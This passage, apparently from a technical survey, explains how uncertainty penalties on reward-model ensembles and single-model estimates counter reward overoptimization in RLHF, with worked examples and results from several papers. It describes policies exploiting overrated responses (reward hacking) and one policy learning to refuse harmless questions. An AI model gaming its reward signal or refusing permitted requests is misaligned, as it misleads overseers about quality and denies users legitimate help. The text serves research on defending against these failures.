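Write r̄ for the mean of the K scores and s² for their variance, the average squared distance from r̄. With the constants fixed, four common rules give the following results for A and B:

| Rule | Combined score | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | r̄ | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| Worst-case optimization | min r_k | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Uncertainty-weighted optimization, λ = 0.5 | r̄ − λs² | 0.998 | 0.984 |
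| Mean minus standard deviation | r̄ − s | 0.94 | 0.55 |

B scores higher under the mean, while A scores higher under the other three rules. A's lead under the variance penalty is only 0.014, and any λ below 0.492 would put B ahead.

Averaging the reward models' scores assumes that their errors largely cancel. It does not penalize disagreement between the models, so Coste and colleagues do not count it as conservative. If one of five models overrates a response by 10 points, the mean still rises by 2, and the policy can gain by producing more such responses.

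The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. It has no coefficient to tune, but it becomes more cautious as members are added. If the scores for a response are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, the expected minimum is 0.85σ below the mean with three members, 1.16σ below with five and 1.54σ below with ten. A single member can also lower the combined score of a good response by wrongly giving it a low score.

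The variance penalty uses every score and lets developers choose how heavily to penalize disagreement. If all scores double, the variance quadruples, so the coefficient λ has to halve to keep the same ranking. The last rule uses the standard deviation, which doubles along with the scores, so it ranks responses the same way at any scale. It has the form of the lower confidence bound from offline learning, but the spread of five scores may be smaller than their error.

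Both rules that penalize spread penalize an unusually high score just as they penalize an unusually low one, so raising one member's score can lower the combined score. A small increase in member k's score r_k changes r̄ − λs² in proportion to 1 − 2λ(r_k − r̄), which is negative once r_k is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. With λ = 0.5 the threshold is one point, and member 3 gives B a score 1.3 above the mean. If member 3 scored B at 3.7 instead of 3.2, B's combined score would fall from 0.984 to 0.934, even though no member's score for B had fallen. The mean and the minimum never fall when a member's score rises.

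### The entropic formula

Hahami and colleagues derive a single rule that contains the mean and the minimum as limits and the variance penalty as a special case. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a distribution p, which for an ensemble gives each member's score probability 1/K. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution q to make the expected reward as low as possible, but pays for every departure from p:

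r̃ = min over q of { Σ q_k r_k + β D_KL(q‖p) }.

Since p gives every member 1/K, the divergence is Σ q_k log(K q_k). Setting the derivative for each q_k to zero, with a multiplier ν to keep the probabilities summing to one, gives

r_k + β(log(K q_k) + 1) − ν = 0,

so q_k is proportional to exp(−r_k/β), and the adversary puts more weight on members that score the response low. Let C be the average of exp(−r_k/β) over the members. Then log(K q_k) = −r_k/β − log C. When we substitute this into the expression being minimized, the terms in r_k cancel and leave

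r̃ = −β log C = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

When β is large, departures from p cost so much that q stays equal to p, and r̃ approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all its weight on the lowest score, and r̃ approaches the minimum. For any β, the result lies between the minimum and the minimum plus β log K. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and so

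r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the KL penalty's coefficient for β, so the developer no longer has to choose λ separately. They note that the adversary's coefficient could be any multiple of β.

At β = 1, the exact formula gives A 0.998 and B 1.07, so it prefers B. The variance penalty with the matching λ = 0.5 gave B 0.984 and preferred A. It was too pessimistic because B's scores are far from normally distributed. A normal distribution with B's mean and variance would put about 8% of its probability below zero, although no member scored B below 0.2. The error grows as β shrinks:

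| β | Matching λ | A, exact | B, exact | B, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.33 | −7.26 |

When β is 0.5 or lower, the variance penalty gives B a score below its lowest individual score, which no reweighting of the members could produce. For this pair, the two rules choose different responses only when β is between about 0.88 and 1.02. Even when they choose the same response, the size of the error matters in reinforcement learning, because the combined reward affects how much training raises or lowers each response's probability.

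The same mathematics can also reward uncertainty. A policy with a KL penalty can be read as a Bayesian posterior. The reference policy is the prior, and a response with reward r counts as "optimal" with probability exp(r/β), after shifting rewards so that none is above zero. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward gives a posterior proportional to π_ref(y|x) E[exp(r/β)], and therefore an effective reward of

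r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)].

This is never below the mean, and for a normal distribution it equals μ + σ²/(2β). At β = 1 it gives B a score of 2.54. Member k alone would multiply a response's weight by the factor w_k = exp(r_k/β), and the two signs correspond to different averages of these factors. The Bayesian calculation uses their arithmetic mean, the mean reward uses their geometric mean, and the cautious formula uses their harmonic mean, which small values dominate. At β = 1, B's factors run from 1.2 to 24.5, and their arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 12.7, 6.7 and 2.9.

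Probability theory alone does not require an uncertainty penalty. A learner that maximized its expected reward minus the KL penalty would use the mean reward, because that objective is linear in the reward r. The uncertainty penalty comes from assuming an adversary, and it makes sense when optimization tends to find responses that a reward model overrates.

The formula also recommends a much larger λ than Coste and colleagues used. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, they set λ to 0.5, while the formula gives 50. At λ = 50, B would score about −90 under the variance penalty but 0.22, almost the minimum, under the exact formula. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for poorly calibrated variances. Their paper reports no experiments, so it does not show whether their λ would train a better policy.

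A small ensemble also gives a poor estimate of the variance. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. In the example, lowering B's variance by less than 2% would reverse the variance penalty's choice. B's score also depends on the divisor used to calculate the variance. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squared distances by K − 1 instead of K, which lowers the score from 0.984 to 0.755.

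Despite this error, they recommend the variance form as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores give even less information about the rest of the distribution's shape. When the members are treated as a sample from a wider distribution, the exact formula is too optimistic on average, since a few members may miss the worst plausible scores, and a single very low score can dominate it. But the exact formula can't fall below the lowest member's score, which is an advantage when β is small.

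### Cheaper ensembles

Five separate 7-billion-parameter reward models have 35 billion parameters in total, and each model must score every response that training produces. Most of the savings in memory and computation come from sharing parts of the network between the models.

In the simplest design, all ensemble members share one Transformer, the main body of the network, and each member has its own final linear layer, or *head*. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) gives the size of such an ensemble as M + kL parameters, where M is the size of the Transformer, L is the size of one head and k is the number of members. L is tiny compared with M, so extra members barely increase the total.

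Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, compared three reward heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter network with three separate reward models of that size. For both designs, they used the minimum of the three scores as the reward and evaluated the resulting policies with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The designs reached similar gold scores, but the shared network needed one pass through the preference data instead of three. These were initial experiments on a single instruction dataset.

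Sharing the network limits what the members can disagree about. If f(x, y) is the vector of features that the shared network computes and w_k is member k's head, then member k's score is w_kᵀf(x, y) and the variance across members is fᵀVf, where V is the covariance of the heads. The heads can disagree about an unusual combination of features, but if the network gives a strange response the same features as a good one, every head gives the two responses the same score. In offline learning, Ghasemipour and colleagues also found ensembles that shared most of a network unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work in which disagreement among such heads was only weakly related to the reward model's error. They suggest that the summarization tasks used there may explain why their own result differed.

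Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets ensemble members differ throughout the network while adding a moderate number of parameters. It freezes a weight matrix W and learns an update BA, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. Each member has its own A and B. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) built a five-member ensemble on Llama2-7B by training only 1.25% as many parameters as the full model has.

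Ordinary LoRA members were too alike. Their disagreement rose quickly as the policy moved away from its starting point, up to a KL divergence of about 50, but after that it did little to separate good responses from those of overoptimized policies. Zhai and colleagues therefore added a training term that encourages the members' A matrices to differ. The term stacks the five matrices into one and rewards a large ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the matrices have equal singular values, making five identical members completely independent increases this ratio by a factor of √5, about 2.2. With the new term, disagreement rose more gradually as training went on.

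The method makes the members' weights differ, but this does not guarantee that their disagreement measures missing knowledge. The preference loss applies to the ensemble's average score, so training does not directly require each member to predict the labels well. Accuracy on test comparisons rose from 71.0% to 72.0% on Llama2-7B but stayed at 69.7% on a smaller model.

Zhai and colleagues penalize uncertainty by subtracting a multiple of u − ū from the ensemble's average score, where u is the standard deviation of its members' scores and ū is the average of u over all samples seen so far. A response whose scores vary by the average amount therefore loses nothing, and one whose scores vary less gains a bonus. Subtracting ū does not change how responses rank at any given moment, because it is the same for all of them.

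Weight averaging goes further and keeps only one network. In Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, each reward model starts from the same pretrained language model, but training varies the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings. The final reward model uses the average of their weights,

φ̄ = (φ₁ + … + φ_M)/M,

and costs no more to run than a single model.

Averaging the weights of neural networks normally ruins them. It works here because the shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned weights close enough together that models between them are also accurate. For small differences, the average score of the separate models is

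(1/M) Σ r_{φ_i}(x, y) ≈ r_φ̄(x, y) + ∇r_φ̄(x, y) · (1/M) Σ (φ_i − φ̄),

and the last sum is zero, so to this order the averaged network gives the mean of the ensemble's scores.

Weight averaging also seems to filter out some of what individual runs learn by chance. Ramé and colleagues analyse a simple model in which each run learns feature j with probability p_j. Averaging the scores of many runs gives that feature a weight proportional to p_j, but averaging the runs' weights makes it proportional to p_j², because averaging shrinks both the feature and the final layer's use of it. A feature that 20% of runs learn keeps 20% of its influence under score averaging but only 4% under weight averaging. When the researchers swapped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the score ensemble did and was more accurate on responses from other models.

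In summarization, a larger language model preferred a policy trained with the averaged weights of six reward models over one trained with the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging weights also beat an ensemble that averaged scores, but that ensemble had only two members because of the compute it required.

Averaging the weights of several reward models keeps whatever every run learns, including mistakes. If each reward model relies mainly on a summary's length, Ramé and colleagues expect the averaged model to do so too. Weight averaging also can't combine models with different architectures or pretraining, as an ordinary ensemble can. And because the averaged model returns only one score, developers can't penalize disagreement unless they also keep and run the separate models.

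## Estimating uncertainty from a single reward model

Several groups have tried to estimate uncertainty from one reward model, to avoid the extra computation of an ensemble. Some methods measure how firmly the preference data determine the model's weights. Others train the model to predict a range of rewards, or measure how far a response is from familiar text. A response can have low uncertainty by one measure and high uncertainty by another, so the choice of measure determines which responses lose reward.

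### Uncertainty in the scoring layer

A reward model's scoring layer takes the *embedding* e(x, y), a vector of d numbers, and computes its dot product with the layer's weights w to give the score r(x, y) = wᵀe(x, y). A Bayesian last-layer method keeps the rest of the network fixed and infers which values of w are plausible given the comparisons.

With a normal prior on w and the Bradley–Terry likelihood, the posterior distribution of w has no simple formula. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. The covariance of this normal distribution is H⁻¹, where H = Λ + cI. Here Λ is the matrix that the theory of pessimism uses for preference data, built from embeddings, and c sets the strength of the prior. The width for a response y relative to a baseline y₀ is again √(vᵀH⁻¹v), with v = e(x, y) − e(x, y₀). If embeddings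 have 4,096 numbers, H has about 17 million entries. For all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is why such methods are often applied only to the last layer.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a closely related estimate:

U(x, y) = b √(e(x, y)ᵀ M⁻¹ e(x, y)), with M = cI + Σ eeᵀ.

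The sum runs over every chosen and rejected response in the preference data, and b grows with the level of confidence required. U is small for an embedding that resembles many in the data and large for one that points in a direction that is rare in the data. Developers can invert M once, and computing U for each new response then takes about d² multiplications.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the predicted reward differs from the true reward by at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and a condition on its neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the outputs for others. The constant covers errors that no choice of w could remove. The researchers drop it when they compare responses because it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only an upper limit, and the errors it covers could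 be large for some responses and absent for others.

They concentrate on w because it comes only from the preference data, while the embedding is shaped by pretraining on a vast body of text. They cite experiments in which retraining just the last layer on a small dataset without misleading cues made a network much less dependent on those cues.

M sums over single responses, while H sums over the differences between the two responses in each pair. Suppose the data contain 10,000 pairs, half of them between two long answers and half between two short ones. Let one coordinate of the embedding be +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, and let it be unrelated to the other coordinates. These pairs contain no information about the value of length. In H, every difference in this coordinate is zero, so its diagonal entry stays at c. In M, the entry is c + 20,000. With b = c = 1, the uncertainty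 along this coordinate is 1 using H and 0.007 using M. A low U computed with M therefore means that annotators saw similar responses, but not necessarily that we know how they would rank them.

U has an advantage over a few scoring heads on a shared network because M⁻¹ has full rank, which makes U nonzero in every direction of the embedding space. The covariance matrix of five heads has rank at most four, so in 4,096 dimensions the heads agree exactly along at least 4,092 independent directions. Neither method can distinguish two responses with the same embedding.

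### A test against the gold reward

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the uncertainty U rises when the reward model makes errors. They used a 13-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold reward model and 7-billion-parameter Llama models as the policy and the proxy reward model, with one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries. Every 10 steps of PPO, they saved the policy's responses and recorded the gold reward, the proxy reward and U.

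On both datasets, U rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers also tried an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, about as large in total as the single proxy. Disagreement among these models followed the gap less closely than U did, and on the summaries it did not rise steadily with the gap. Adding two more models did not help. The researchers suggest that the smaller models learned the preferences poorly, so the comparison may reflect model size more than the choice of estimator.

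The result is better evidence about the course of a training run than about single responses. U and the gap both grow during training, so they could be correlated only because both increase with drift. A stricter test would take responses from the same training step and check whether the proxy overrates those with higher U.

### Training against the worst plausible scoring layer

The obvious use of U is to subtract it from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues instead propose adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), which finds the single scoring layer that is worst for the policy as a whole. Let ŵ be the fitted weights. The policy maximizes

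min over w of { E_π[wᵀe(x, y)] − E[wᵀe(x, y_ref)] } − β D_KL(π‖π_ref),

where w can be any vector with (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ b². The reference responses y_ref serve as a baseline and can be any acceptable answers, such as good ones from annotators or samples from the initial policy.

The inner minimum has an exact solution. Let g be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the reference responses. The expression in braces equals wᵀg, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its lowest value over the allowed set is

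ŵᵀg − b √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

In training, this amounts to giving each response the reward

r(x, y) − b e(x, y)ᵀM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g).

A response's reward falls if its embedding points the same way as the policy's average drift, as measured through M⁻¹, and rises if it points the opposite way. An unusual embedding isn't penalized if it is orthogonal to the drift under the same measure.

AdvPO is therefore less pessimistic than a penalty on each response. Suppose half of the policy's responses differ from the baseline embedding by v and the other half by −v. A per-response penalty relative to that baseline is b√(vᵀM⁻¹v) for each response. AdvPO's penalty is zero because the average drift is zero. If an error in w makes the rewards for one half too high, it makes the rewards for the other half too low by the same amount, so the policy gains nothing from the error on average. This reasoning assumes that errors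 are linear in the embedding. If the reward model overrates both halves for unrelated reasons, AdvPO still applies no penalty, even though the rewards are too high.

To test the method in practice, the researchers trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs. They combined GPT-4's verdicts with human labelling, because GPT-4's choice often depended on the order of the responses. The figures below are percentages of comparisons, with ties left out:

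| Comparison | Dialogues: win / lose | Summaries: win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of U per response, against PPO | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| Penalty of U per response, against a three-member ensemble penalty | 39.5 / 31.0 | 64 / 26 |
| AdvPO, against PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

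On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage seems to come from the reference responses. It led plain PPO by 57 percentage points, but its lead over a version of PPO with the same references was only 16. In the gold-reward experiments, AdvPO also kept the policy's KL divergence small, so some of its protection may come from changing the policy less.

### Predicted ranges of reward

A reward model can also learn to output a range. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, add a second output to the network, so that each response gets a mean reward μ and a standard deviation s. The probability that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ is the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the rewards that the two distributions allow:

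P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = E[σ(z)], where z is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂².

This average has no simple formula, so the researchers estimate it by sampling z. The model, called PURM, otherwise trains on ordinary preference pairs.

Training raises s where the model gets the order wrong and lowers it where the order is right, because spread moves the predicted probability toward 50%. If the chosen response leads by two points and neither score has any spread, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 88%. A combined standard deviation of 2 lowers this to 78%. If the model has the order backwards, the same spread raises that probability from 12% to 22%.

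The labels for a pair do not determine s, though. A lead of 1.24 points with no spread also gives 78%, so no number of labels on that pair could distinguish the two explanations. If annotators split evenly, equal means fit the labels with any value of s.

Sun and colleagues do not penalize s directly. They calculate how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient

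B = √(2s₁s₂/(s₁² + s₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(s₁² + s₂²))),

which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones. The uncertainty u is the average overlap, and the policy receives the reward μ − λu. The distributions for comparison come from two running lists, which store μ and s for the responses that the policy samples. The penalty begins after the lists hold 100 entries and uses at most the latest million. So u compares a response with the policy's own output, and the reward model's training data play no part in it.

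Overlap behaves oddly as a measure of doubt. These are the values for four responses against a stored response with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Mean μ | Standard deviation s | Overlap B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.54 |

The response with a mean of 4 and a narrow range counts as the most certain. Sun and colleagues intend this, since they consider a reward far from all the others hard to confuse with them. But a wrongly inflated reward also lies far from the others. If every stored response has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ is 10 as in their experiments, an average response loses 10 points and one with an inflated mean of 4 loses 1.4. The inflated response's lead grows from 4 points to 12.6. A response with a mean of −4 also loses only 1.4 and ends up above the average one. The varied scores in real lists weaken the effect,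 but a score well above the rest still gets a smaller penalty than a typical one.

Two tests offer limited support for u. When the researchers reversed a growing share of the training labels, u rose until half were reversed and then fell, while the disagreement of a five-member ensemble did not follow this pattern. But reversing labels also brings the means closer together, because neither response in a pair wins consistently when half the labels are reversed, and closer means increase the overlap. In the other test, u was higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese datasets than on ordinary chat. Each figure is an average over pairs within one dataset, so a high value may only mean that the model gave the dataset's responses similar scores. It does not show that u would flag an unfamiliar response that received a high score.

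The method still helped in policy training. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and had GPT-4o-mini compare its answers with those of GPT-4o. With an ordinary reward model, the win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. With the minimum of five reward models, it peaked at 50.3% after 896 steps, and with PURM, at 54.7% after 960 steps. Penalizing s worked less well than penalizing overlap, and with λ = 50 the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model learned to refuse harmless questions that the PURM policy answered, such as how to get clothes for free. It is unclear from the experiment why a penalty that favours outlying scores would raise the win rate.

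### When the range reflects disagreement

A wide predicted range can reflect aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. As more labels are collected, an aleatoric range settles at the actual spread of the annotators' labels.

In 2024, Dorka applied quantile regression to reward models, training the network to predict chosen quantiles of the ratings instead of their mean. For the 10% quantile, the training loss adds 0.1 for each point by which a rating exceeds the prediction and 0.9 for each point by which it falls short. The total loss is lowest when a tenth of the ratings lie below the prediction.

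Suppose half of the annotators rate a funny wedding toast 9 and the other half rate it 3, while everyone rates a bland toast 5. With enough labels, the funny toast's 10% and 90% quantiles are 3 and 9. Maximizing the mean favors the funny toast, by 6 to 5, while maximizing the 10% quantile favors the bland one, by 5 to 3. Penalizing this spread steers a policy toward answers that nobody minds, but it doesn't address mistakes in the reward model. Favoring such answers may still be sensible for medical advice, where serious harm to a few people can outweigh a small average gain.

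A predicted range is no more trustworthy than a predicted mean for responses far from the training data. The same network learns to predict both from the same examples, and the loss does not require the range to widen for a response unlike any of them. If annotators agreed about everything in the training set, the model may well predict a narrow range for gibberish.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) lowers the reward where an ensemble of Q-functions disagrees and where annotators' ratings vary. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward has an upper limit that rises with both the disagreement and the variation. In small grid worlds, it reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Singha used simulated annotators, and the other tests involved simulated robots, so the result provides little evidence about language models.

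### Tokens outside the preference data

Distance-based methods measure how unfamiliar a response is, without using its score. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, do this one token at a time. They define π_D(a|s) as the probability that token a follows text s in the reward model's training data. A token is *supported* if this probability is above zero, and a response is supported if all its tokens are. To estimate π_D, they keep the language model's original next-token output alongside the scoring layer, so one network produces both the reward and the estimate.

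The penalty applies to the value of a token and leaves the reward itself unchanged. When the learner updates its estimate of Q(s, a), the expected future reward after adding token a to text s, it uses the target

r(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, a′)] if π_D(a|s) > 0, and r_min/(1 − γ) otherwise,

where r_min is the lowest possible reward. An unsupported token thus gets the worst value that any token could have. Dai and colleagues prove that once the policy uses only supported tokens, those tokens keep exactly the values they would have had without the penalty. Until then, a supported token can lose value if the policy tends to follow it with an unsupported one.

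The researchers tested whether support identifies the responses that a reward model can score accurately. They collected the responses the policy produced during training, paired them with the initial model's responses to the same prompts, and checked whether the proxy and the gold model scored the same one higher. The two agreed on 75.91% of pairs of supported responses and 58.10% of pairs of unsupported ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so they may also have been more heavily optimized. Lack of support would then account for only part of the difference.

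A strict zero can't be applied to a neural network, because its output layer gives every token some positive probability. Any practical version needs a cutoff, which penalizes long responses more often than short ones. If one token in 10,000 falls below the cutoff by chance, about 5% of 500-token responses and 18% of 2,000-token responses contain such a token. The method can also miss errors in ordinary wording, such as a confident false statement, because every token in them may be supported.

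### Prediction error as a penalty

*From Curiosity to Caution* measures unfamiliarity inside the reward model. The idea reverses random network distillation, an exploration method in which an agent earns a bonus for reaching states where one network fails to predict the output of another. The method, called caution, turns this bonus into a penalty, in four steps:

1. Take the internal state of the frozen reward model after its tenth layer as the target T(x, y).
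2. Sample responses from the policy to a set of training prompts. No labels are necessary.
3. Train a separate, simpler network P(x, y) to predict T on these responses by minimizing the average of ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖².
4. For each new response, calculate the error α(x, y) = ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖² and score the response by r(x, y) − λα(x, y).

The error should be small for responses like those in step 2 and larger for unusual ones. The researchers rescale both reward and error to mean zero and variance one before combining them. When comparing weights, they label λ = 1 as the penalty alone, so in the experiments λ acts as a mixing weight, as in (1 − λ)r − λα.

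They tested caution with best-of-n sampling from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project and an exact answer check as the gold reward. The predictor learned only from the policy's answers to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The tests also covered MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the highest value for any n up to 512 followed by the value at n = 512:

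| Selection by | GSM8K: peak / final | MATH-500: peak / final | BIG-Bench Hard: peak / final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the combination limits the loss of accuracy at large n, as pessimism should. Accuracy falls nearly 8 points between its peak and n = 512 with the reward model alone, but only 1.5 points with the combination, which also performs better than either of its parts alone. The paper's appendix gives λ as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits these results, because a weight of 0.2 gave a final accuracy of 72.5% in the comparison of weights.

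Examples from GSM8K suggest that the penalty reacts partly to answer format. The prompt told the model to put its final number after four hash signs. Among 1,000 responses to a question about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution without this ending first, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, the penalty raised a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to 1st. The researchers note that on easier problems the penalty helps by filtering out badly formatted answers, many of which are otherwise correct. Some of the gain may therefore come from choosing answers that the grader can read.

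### When the penalty alone does best

On the two harder datasets, the best rule uses λ = 1, which removes the reward model's estimate of quality from the score. The rule then picks the response whose internal representation is easiest to predict for a predictor trained on GSM8K answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, its accuracy is 22.1% at n = 512, twice that of the combination and 13 times that of the reward model alone.

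The comparison is more informative about the reward model than about the penalty. When n = 1, all three rules choose the only available response, so they start from the same accuracy. Apart from sampling noise, that accuracy can't exceed the reward model's peak of 17.3%, so choosing the most typical response gains about 5 points or more over a single sample. Choosing the response with the highest reward among 512 gives an accuracy of only 1.7%. This is lower than guessing would score, since many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers, and the chosen responses probably include many whose answers the grader could not read. Either way, the reward model's top choices were worse than random ones, and giving its score any weight reduced accuracy.

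A lower confidence bound can't correct a reward that is misleading even among typical responses, because it assumes the reward is informative wherever uncertainty is low and only subtracts a margin elsewhere. The right weight for such a reward is zero or less, and finding this out requires checking answers. The best λ on GSM8K was 0.8, but on BIG-Bench Hard the penalty alone did better than the combination that worked on GSM8K.

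Another difficulty is that the predictor is trained on the policy's typical responses, which the researchers use as a convenient substitute for the reward model's own training distribution. A response that is typical of the policy can therefore avoid the penalty even if it is unlike anything the reward model trained on, while a response that is rare for the policy can lose reward even if the preference data covers it well. In this form, caution resembles a KL penalty more than an estimate of the region where the reward model has been validated, although it is calculated separately for each response. The next-token estimate of Dai and colleagues is closer to that region because it models the preference data directly.

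### Why the target matters

The researchers also tried the original form of random network distillation, in which the target is a network with random weights. On GSM8K, the two targets gave the following final accuracies at n = 512:

| λ | Target from the reward model | Random target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reward model alone) | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| 0.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
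| 0.8 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 (penalty alone) | 79.8 | 72.9 |

The random target reduced the decline slightly, but its peak accuracy across all n was no higher than the reward model's 78.9%. The researchers conclude that the target's features must be meaningful for the task.

This finding sits awkwardly with the paper's theory, which assumes random targets. In its simplest version, responses are vectors y, the target is W*y, and the predictor is Wy with random starting weights W₀. The gradient of the squared error is 2(W − W*)yyᵀ. If every training response lies in a subspace V, each update changes only how W acts on V. For a new response, let y_⊥ be the part that lies outside V. After training, the prediction error is

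‖(W₀ − W*)y_⊥‖²,

which grows with the distance from V. The calculation explains how prediction error can signal unfamiliar input. It does not explain why features from the reward model worked so much better than random ones.

Real networks also generalize beyond their training data, which weakens the signal. A strong predictor can reproduce the target even on unusual responses, which leaves no error to penalize. A predictor built like the reward model reached a training error of 0.127, while a simpler one that shared word embeddings in the same way reached 0.242. The simpler one gave the better final accuracy, 82.2% against 80.2%. The method therefore works best when the predictor is accurate but not too accurate, and finding the right level takes experiments with known answers.

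All these results come from choosing among samples. Reinforcement learning would apply more optimization pressure, because the policy could learn to produce responses that score highly and are easy to predict.

### Signals that can rise without disagreement

Ensemble members can agree on a response's score even when their training data gives no basis for it. For example, suppose five scoring layers use the same embedding and are trained to convergence on the same comparisons, with a small penalty on large weights. Their loss has a single minimum, so all five end with the same w and give every response the same score. The Laplace width √(vᵀH⁻¹v) and U don't depend on differences between training runs. The width is still large in any direction the comparisons didn't test, and U is still large in any direction the responses rarely took.

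The prediction error in caution can rise for the same reason, since it depends on the response's internal features and not on its score. The next-token test of Dai and colleagues would likewise mark a strange phrase as unsupported, however many reward models gave it a high score. Predicted ranges are not guaranteed to rise, because PURM's standard deviation and a quantile range are both learned estimates. PURM's overlap penalty even falls as a score moves away from the rest.

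Distance from the data measures only how unfamiliar a response is. If a reward model has learned to overrate length from data full of long answers, those answers are familiar and lie in a direction the data covers well, so none of the distance-based penalties would lower their inflated scores much.

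## Uncertainty penalties compared with a fixed KL penalty

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt in one of three ways. O is an ordinary response, V is a sound improvement, and U is an exploit, a poor response that the reward model overrates. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the variance comes from an ensemble.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Variance |
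|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0.01 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| U | 0.01 | 2 | −2 | 4 |

Training with a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. V and U start with the same probability and get the same multiplier, so they end with the same probability p for any β. The expected true reward is therefore 2p − 2p = 0. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is e⁴, about 55, and the policy produces V and U 26% of the time each. Its expected proxy reward rises from 0.04 to 1.05, while its expected true reward stays at 0. A larger β makes both responses rarer.

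Subtracting λ times the variance from each reward, with λ = 0.5, changes the rewards for O, V and U to 0, 1.95 and 0. With β still at 0.5, the policy gives O a probability of 0.660, V 0.333 and U 0.007, and the expected true reward is 2(0.333 − 0.007), or about 0.65.

The coefficients λ and β are both fixed, but the uncertainty penalty varies by response and is 0.05 for V and 2 for U. The KL penalty also varies by response, but its value for response y, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), depends only on how much more often the policy produces y than the reference model does. In the policy trained without the uncertainty penalty, the KL penalty is 1.64 for both V and U. The whole improvement comes from the variances. If the ensemble had also given U a variance of 0.1, the two responses would again be equally likely and the expected true reward would be zero.

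### The KL penalty as a form of pessimism

The KL penalty doesn't use an uncertainty estimate, so a bad estimate can't distort it. It also protects fluency. Suppose a garbled 200-token response contains 20 tokens that are each ten times less likely under the reference policy than a natural choice. The whole response is then 10²⁰ times less likely under that policy than a fluent one, and at β = 0.1 it needs 4.6 extra points of reward to become equally likely after optimization. An ensemble's uncertainty penalty doesn't provide this protection if its members give the garbled text similar scores.

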